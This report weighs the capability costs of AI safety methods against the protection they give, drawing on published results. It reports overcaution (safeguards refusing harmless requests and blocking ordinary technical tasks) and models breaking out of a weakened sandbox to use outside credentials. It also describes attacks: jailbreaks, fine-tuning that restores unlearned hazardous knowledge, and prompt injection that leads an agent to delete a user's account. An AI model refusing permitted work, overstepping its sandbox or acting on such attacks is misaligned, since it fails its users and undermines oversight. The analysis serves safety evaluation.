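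Ri and colleagues conclude that the defences mostly exchange one kind of error for the other, either answering harmful requests or refusing harmless ones. The Qwen results are somewhat better than that conclusion suggests. RAPO, which trains a model to do more safety analysis on riskier requests, prevented 52 harmful answers per hundred harmful requests and added 29 refusals per hundred harmless ones. On GPT-OSS-20B, however, RAPO made both errors more common. STAR-1 made GPT-OSS-20B refuse fewer requests of both kinds, so the same training data can make one model overcautious and another too permissive.

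Defences that don't change the weights can have the same effect. When its chain of thought started with a short safety reminder, Olmo-3-7B-Think answered 30.7% of harmful requests, down from 70.6%, but refused 49.1% of harmless ones, up from 21.2%. A developer who adds such a reminder to an already cautious model should measure refusals again.

Longer reasoning is unlikely to correct these mistakes. A simple classifier using the activations at the first token of the chain of thought could predict refusals with 76% to 88% balanced accuracy. Turning reasoning on changed the usual outcome for at most 30% of requests, and it did not reduce both kinds of error in any of the four models.

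### The chat template

A chat template is the set of markers that separates the user's messages from the model's answers. Xhonneux and colleagues found that researchers tested models for safety with the template but ran MMLU and similar tests without it. The safety score may therefore come from a cautious mode and the capability score from a permissive one, even though users of a chat assistant always get the mode with the template.

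The way multiple-choice tests are usually scored adds to the problem, because it compares only the probabilities of the answer letters. If a model gives "Sorry" a probability of 90% and the correct letter, B, a probability of 6%, with less for the other letters, the test marks the answer as correct, although a user would almost certainly get a refusal.

To measure the effect, Xhonneux and colleagues turned the template on and gave the models 40 everyday requests, such as "Tell me a story" and "Explain how to bake a chocolate cake". CAPO, in the table, is a method related to CAT that uses preference training and no ordinary conversations.

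| Model | MMLU | Everyday requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 60.3% | 100% |
| R2D2 | 61.7% | 42.5% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 69.4% | 97.5% |
| Phi-3-Mini, CAT | 67.3% | 65% |
| Phi-3-Mini, CAPO | 67.2% | 90% |

R2D2 scored higher on MMLU than Zephyr-7B, which comes from the same base model, but refused 23 of the 40 requests. The two adversarially trained versions of Phi-3-Mini had almost the same MMLU score, but one refused 14 requests and the other refused 4. Forty requests are too few to estimate refusal rates precisely, but these gaps are large.

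A test can miss the problem even with the template on, because whether the model refuses also depends on how a request is worded. R2D2 refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?" It likewise refused a command to give bomb-making instructions but answered the polite version. The harmful requests in its training data were mostly commands, so it had apparently learned to refuse commands. A test of only polite questions would overstate the model's usefulness and, if the questions were harmful, could also reveal a gap in its safety.

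### A minimum test set

A developer can check for these losses with six groups of tests, using the product's chat template and letting the model write full answers. The developer should also run each test on the original model and on the versions that use only one of the safety methods.

| Test | What to include |
|---|---|
| Reasoning | Mathematics and science problems that need worked answers, with enough tokens to finish them |
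| Code | Programming tasks, scored by running the programs |
| Long tasks with tools | Work that takes many steps and involves reading files and web pages, some containing forget-set words |
| Harmless requests that look harmful | Commands and polite questions, alongside everyday requests |
| Neighbouring knowledge | Questions on the subjects closest to each forget set, and on any facts the model learned in earlier fine-tuning |
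| Earlier protections | The tests and attacks used when each protection was added, including relearning |

Reasoning needs its own test because it can collapse while MMLU scores stay level, as it did in Wang and colleagues' experiments. Coding is closely related to some of the material being unlearned, since the WMDP cybersecurity forget set consists of passages from GitHub.

Long tasks give trigger words more chances to appear. If one in 50 web pages contains such a word, an agent that reads 50 pages has a 64% chance of encountering at least one. Dang and colleagues tested mainly short questions, so their results don't show whether one trigger would spoil a whole task or only the step where it appears.

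MMLU has too few questions on each neighbouring subject to detect moderate losses. A test needs about 770 questions for a five-point drop to exceed two standard errors, assuming the errors in the two models' scores are independent. MMLU has 166 questions on virology. Comparing the models' answers question by question reduces the number needed. The harmless biology papers that Li and colleagues collected but didn't use could supply material for new questions.

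The developer should repeat the tests of earlier protections even after a change meant only to restore capability. Random noise augmentation is such a change, and a WMDP score alone would not show that it had made relearning easier.

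## Weighing the capability lost against the protection gained

After these tests, a developer knows how much capability each safety method removes and which risks it reduces, but must still decide which methods to keep. No single limit on lost MMLU points suits every model, because a method that stops one attacker may do nothing against another.

### Choosing which layers to keep

The decision can follow four steps:

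1. Name the threat: who might attack the model, what they want from it, and whether they can only send prompts or can also change the weights.
2. Measure how much protection each layer adds under the strongest attack these people could realistically carry out. This means attacking the model with and without the layer, and letting the attacker adapt to each version.
3. Measure the layer's marginal cost on the work the model is meant to do.
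4. Drop a layer that adds little protection for its cost, then measure the remaining layers again.

The repeat measurement is necessary because two layers may stop the same attacks. In that case, removing either one alone doesn't reduce protection, and a developer who removed both on that evidence would lose all the protection they gave.

Suppose a developer has an unlearned model and is considering adversarial training, which would lower the model's MMLU score by two points. The developer has decided in advance to give up each MMLU point only if attack success falls by at least five points.

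| Invented figures | Unlearning only | Unlearning and adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 58% | 56% |
| Attack success, prompts only | 40% | 8% |
| Attack success, attacker has the weights | 90% | 88% |

The second layer is worth adding if attackers can only send prompts, because it lowers attack success by 16 points for each point of capability lost. If they have the weights, the reduction is only one point per point lost, which isn't enough to justify the layer. Even that reduction may be due to chance, since a difference of two points has a standard error of about 2.2 points with 400 attempts on each model.

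Requiring a five-point reduction in attack success for each point of capability lost is a value judgement, which experiments cannot settle. A developer worried about a weapon that could kill thousands of people would accept a much smaller reduction for the same loss of capability.

A second layer's results on its own say little about what it adds. If $p_A$ is the share of attacks that get past the first layer, and $p_{B|A}$ is the share of those that also get past the second, then the share that gets past both is

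$$p_A \times p_{B|A} .$$

If two layers each miss 10% of attacks and their misses are independent, 1% of attacks get past both. If the misses have a correlation of 0.5, 5.5% get past both, which means the second layer stops less than half of the attacks that beat the first. The developer should therefore test the second layer on attacks that have already beaten the first.

### Protection that disappears under attack

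Testing without an attacker can make the weakest protection look like the best buy. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, compared three protected versions of Zephyr-7B. One had RMU, one had NPO with a retain term, and one had DPO training to refuse questions on the same hazardous subjects. They then tried several ways to recover the hidden biology knowledge:

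| | No protection | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 58.1% | 57.1% | 52.1% | 49.7% |
| WMDP biology, no attack | 64.4% | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| WMDP biology, adversarial text before the question | – | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| WMDP biology, fine-tuned on ten harmless examples | – | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |

Before the attacks, RMU, DPO and NPO seemed to protect about equally well, and RMU had by far the smallest capability loss. Fine-tuning on ten examples then recovered 92% of the knowledge hidden by RMU, 80% of that hidden by DPO and 66% of that hidden by NPO, with little effect on MMLU. The examples contained nothing hazardous, and Łucki and colleagues describe them as unrelated to the hidden knowledge, but they came from the retain set, which covers neighbouring subjects such as general biology.

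With a thousand such examples, all three models recovered the knowledge completely. Against an attacker who can fine-tune the weights, none of these methods would give enough protection to justify even the one-point drop in MMLU that RMU caused.

The results for adversarial text are less one-sided. RMU still kept the WMDP score 10.5 points below the unprotected model's, while DPO kept it 15.4 points below and NPO 18.4. RMU gave the least protection in total but the most for each MMLU point lost, so a developer who needs a minimum level of protection can't choose a method by that ratio alone. These figures probably overstate the danger from someone limited to prompts, because the researchers used the model's weights to find the adversarial text, and in conversation the attacked RMU model often gave confident wrong answers.

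Łucki and colleagues conclude that unlearning mostly hides knowledge, as refusal training does, and they question whether it has any practical advantage. Their results support the first claim better than the second. RMU, an unlearning method, was easier to undo than DPO refusal training under most of the attacks. But NPO, another unlearning method, resisted every attack better than DPO did, by 3 to 10 points, and it also lowered MMLU scores less.

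### Exclusive Unlearning

Some methods from 2026 resist prompts much better. Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026), in *Exclusive Unlearning*, avoid having to list everything dangerous by making the model forget all but one chosen subject. Their loss is

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}\big[\log p_\theta(x)\big]-(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in\text{retain}}\big[\log p_\theta(x)\big].$$

In the first term, $x$ is text the model generated. Training gradually flattens the model's predictions on this text until every possible next token has nearly equal probability. The second term is ordinary training on the subject to keep, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. When the finished model's predictions are close to uniform, the surrounding program returns a fixed refusal instead of gibberish.

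The results below are for models that had to keep only medicine. The DPO models also had ordinary training on the medical data.

| Model | Jailbreak success: original, DPO, Exclusive Unlearning | Medical questions: original, Exclusive Unlearning | MMLU: original, Exclusive Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 52.5%, 6.7%, 0.0% | 36.7%, 36.1% | 31.3%, 24.9% |
| Llama 3B | 18.1%, 3.5%, 0.1% | 42.9%, 44.7% | 39.3%, 29.8% |
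| OLMo 1B | 14.2%, 20.8%, 0.0% | 33.9%, 35.4% | 34.5%, 24.0% |
| OLMo 7B | 29.2%, 28.6%, 0.3% | 50.6%, 47.5% | 44.2%, 23.1% |

Jailbreaks almost never worked, and the models stayed about as good at medicine as before. However, three of the four fell to about chance level on MMLU, and the 7B model's score on school mathematics dropped from 71.3% to 0.4%. These losses would ruin a general assistant, but a hospital that wants a model only for medical questions would lose almost nothing it needs. The third step therefore measures lost capability on the model's intended work. Sasaki and colleagues recommend the method only for specialised models.

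It does not solve the problem that Łucki and colleagues found. After fine-tuning on 400 ordinary instructions, attack success rose to about 40%.

The combination of MLP Breaking, CIR and MCU that Xiao and colleagues tested is more promising against fine-tuning, because it reduced capability only slightly and relearning recovered little of the hidden knowledge. A developer would still want to test it against Łucki and colleagues' other attacks, since a method designed to resist one kind of attack may be weak against another.

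### Released weights and hosted models

Once a developer has released a model's weights, anyone can run the model without the original product's filters. All the protection has to be in the model itself and survive fine-tuning. Among the methods covered here, filtering the pretraining data has some of the best evidence that its protection survives fine-tuning, and circuit breaking can protect against some prompt attacks that data filtering misses.

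A developer who hosts the model and keeps the weights private can instead use classifiers to screen prompts and answers and stop dangerous exchanges. Because classifiers don't change the model's weights, they can't lower its MMLU score or undo its unlearning. However, they require extra computing and block some harmless requests.

The extra computing and extra refusals that safety classifiers cause have both fallen quickly. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a system built to protect Anthropic's Claude models added 23.7% to the computing needed to run them and refused an extra 0.38% of conversations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage design that needs less computing. A linear probe, a tiny classifier that uses activations the model has already computed, checks every exchange. If its score passes a threshold, a second classifier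 built from a small Claude model also reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores.

The researchers paid people to search for jailbreaks that would draw out detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five of the questions.

| System | Computing, relative to the older system | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Real traffic refused |
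|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older system | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads prompt and answer together | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in stages | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The 3.5% is a share of the older system's overhead, not of the model's own computing. If the older system added about as much overhead as the one from 2025, the newest system adds less than 1% to the computing needed to run the model. It refused one request in 2,000, and some of those requests were presumably harmful, so its rate of false refusals is even lower.

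The evidence that the newest system is also the most robust is weaker. If it were only as robust as the system with two classifiers in stages, 198,000 attempts would turn up 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, so finding only one could easily be luck. In more than 1,700 hours of trying, nobody found a universal jailbreak that works on all eight questions. The system with two classifiers in stages had passed the same test, but experts outside the bounty programme later broke it with considerable effort and automated tools.

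These results support using layers, as long as the layers fail in different ways. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe and a classifier made less similar mistakes than two classifiers did. Combining the probe with one classifier stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers, and used less compute.

Getting past the classifiers can also make the model less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2% on graduate-level science questions. When the researchers disguised the questions and answers, its score fell to 49% with one known jailbreak and 32.3% with another. Measuring only whether an attack gets an answer would miss this part of the protection.

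### One model with two levels of safeguards

A company that hosts its model can give different users different safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products built on the same model. Fable is open to everyone and has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos. When Fable's classifiers block a request, an older Claude model answers it, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

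Mythos and Fable have identical weights, so comparing them gives an unusually clear measure of how much the added safeguards reduce capability. The blogger paddo (2026) collected the figures for the previous version, 5.1, in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of long technical tasks, Mythos scored 60.9% and Fable 55.8%. The 66 tasks cover subjects such as physics simulation and formal proofs, not cybersecurity, so the safeguards were blocking work they were not meant to block.

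Today's users probably lose less than those 5.1 points. In the footnote that paddo quotes, Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks on which "earlier, less precise" safeguards intervened. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing and that, according to Anthropic, its safeguards are just as robust. Each score also has a standard error of about two points.

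The commentator thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, estimated that the safeguards on the original Fable 5 intervened in something like 5% of ordinary queries, a hundred times the rate of one in 2,000 that Cunningham and colleagues measured. In the model's first days, even "What is protein?" triggered them, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Fable's safeguards cover more subjects, and Anthropic set them to avoid missing dangerous requests. A published false-refusal rate therefore applies only to the system, subjects and threshold for which it was measured.

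thezvi nevertheless defends the cost. Without strict safeguards, Anthropic would not have given the public Mythos, and everyone would have had to use the weaker Opus. On this view, the right comparison is with the model that the company would otherwise have released. Opus 5 scored 52.3% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, so the public gained 3.5 points from Fable 5.1 instead of losing 5.1. The argument holds only if the company really would have withheld the stronger model.

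An added layer can also create a new weakness. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 against prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in a web page or file to take control of the model. In one test, the safeguards sent 64% of the requests to an older model, and the successful attacks all compromised responses from an older model rather than any of Fable's own 2,826. In another test, 21 of the 29 successful attacks were on older models.

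The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older models, because they received the most suspicious requests. But Anthropic found that Fable with its safeguards behaved slightly worse than Mythos alone, since the older models answered some requests Mythos would have refused. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on these results, recommends letting a blocked task fail or passing it to the more robust Opus 5. Either change would keep the classifier and remove this weakness.

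The strongest realistic attack may involve more than one model. The testing company Trajectory Labs spent 74 hours and sent about 6,500 requests trying to get a working cyberattack out of Fable 5.1. It never succeeded with Fable alone, but paddo reports that it succeeded four times using Fable and a second, weaker model.

### Low cost and adoption

Cunningham and colleagues argue for less burdensome safeguards because a method protects nobody if developers won't use it. They say that the 2025 classifiers' refusals and heavy use of computing limited how widely a company could deploy them. Customers also press for less burdensome safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) lists safeguards, price and data retention as subjects of customer feedback that the company was trying to address.

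Adoption can greatly affect how much protection a safety method provides. In a hypothetical example, a method that sharply reduces capability stops 90% of attacks, but only 20% of developers use it, so it stops 18% of attacks across the industry. Another method that reduces capability only slightly stops 60% of attacks, and 80% of developers use it, so it stops 48%.

That calculation assumes that attackers use whichever model they happen to have. This assumption works reasonably well for casual misuse, but a determined attacker can look for the most capable unprotected model. Raising adoption from 20% to 80% may do nothing to stop that attacker if one of the remaining unprotected models is good enough for the purpose. Keeping the capability loss small then matters for a different reason, because stopping the attacker requires nearly every developer of a sufficiently capable model to use the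 method.

The method that loses the least capability does not always offer the best trade-off either. In Łucki and colleagues' comparison, RMU lowered MMLU scores the least but was the easiest to undo by fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues' data filter is a better example of efficient protection, since it took little compute to run and still slowed relearning.

### Safety training and agents

So far, the worst outcome of adding a safety method has been a loss of capability with little gain in protection. Li and Zhao (2026) argue in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* that safety training can even make agents (models that carry out tasks with tools) less safe.

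In one paper's main example, an agent reads a document that asks it to demonstrate account deletion by removing a particular user. The original model refuses, but a version trained to resist prompt injection carries out 78% of such attacks, because they contain none of the words its training linked to danger. The same kind of training also makes agents worse at harmless tasks. Trained models failed at the first step on 47% to 77% of these tasks, compared with 3% for the original model.

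Li and Zhao explain both failures by where the harm lies. Instructions for making a weapon are dangerous whoever asks for them, so a model can learn to recognise them. Deleting an account is harmful only if the user did not authorise it. An action $a$ is safe in this respect if

$$\text{auth}(a)\subseteq A,$$

where $\text{auth}(a)$ is the authority the action uses and $A$ is the authority the user granted. The usual tests record only whether the model refused or complied. They give the same score to an agent that opens one folder and to an agent that takes control of the whole account to do the same job. Li and Zhao conclude that training cannot teach a model to respect $A$, because $A$ is not in the text it reads. They want a separate program to check every action against the user's permissions.

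Their claim that safety training can make a model less safe is well supported. The figures come from their own earlier studies of training against prompt injection, but Ri and colleagues found something similar outside agents, when training on STAR-1 made GPT-OSS-20B answer harmful requests more often.

Some evidence suggests that training can teach restraint. Anthropic put its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment for running programs, and gave them tasks that mostly could not be solved without breaking out. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of more than 1,800 scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security. Part of the drop may be due to the later models recognising the test, since Mythos 5.2 suspected that it was being evaluated more often than other recent Claude models did.

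Developers can also write the user's permissions into the prompt, which puts at least part of $A$ in the text. An outside check is still needed, because a program that blocks account deletion works however the request is worded and doesn't reduce the model's capability. Li and Zhao acknowledge that permissions are hard to specify for open-ended tasks, and a check that is too strict would stop useful work, as an overcautious classifier does.

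### What laboratories accept

Anthropic accepts some loss of usefulness. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 says the company chose "a wider safety margin" because the model had become better at cyberattacks. Anthropic expected the classifiers to keep blocking some harmless requests while it worked to make them more precise.

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sets thresholds for dangerous abilities. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could help someone with basic technical training to make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. It was not certain of this and kept the same biology safeguards as on Fable 5. In this case, the argument for accepting a loss of capability depends on how much harm the model could do, and doubt favours more protection. A developer following the four steps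 above needs to make the same judgement before setting a rate such as five to one.

OpenAI made a similar adjustment in November 2026. According to its system card, quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it changed both models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after finding that the models had become easier to jailbreak. The change presumably made the models refuse more, but the quoted statement does not give the number of harmless requests affected.

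While training the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, Anthropic also limited gains in some skills that could speed up AI development, such as improving the design of language models. Help Net Security reports that the model is about as good at these skills as Opus 5.5, and that Anthropic found no effect on related skills such as coding with tools. Limiting these skills is the protection, so a developer following the four steps would count only the damage to other skills as a loss.
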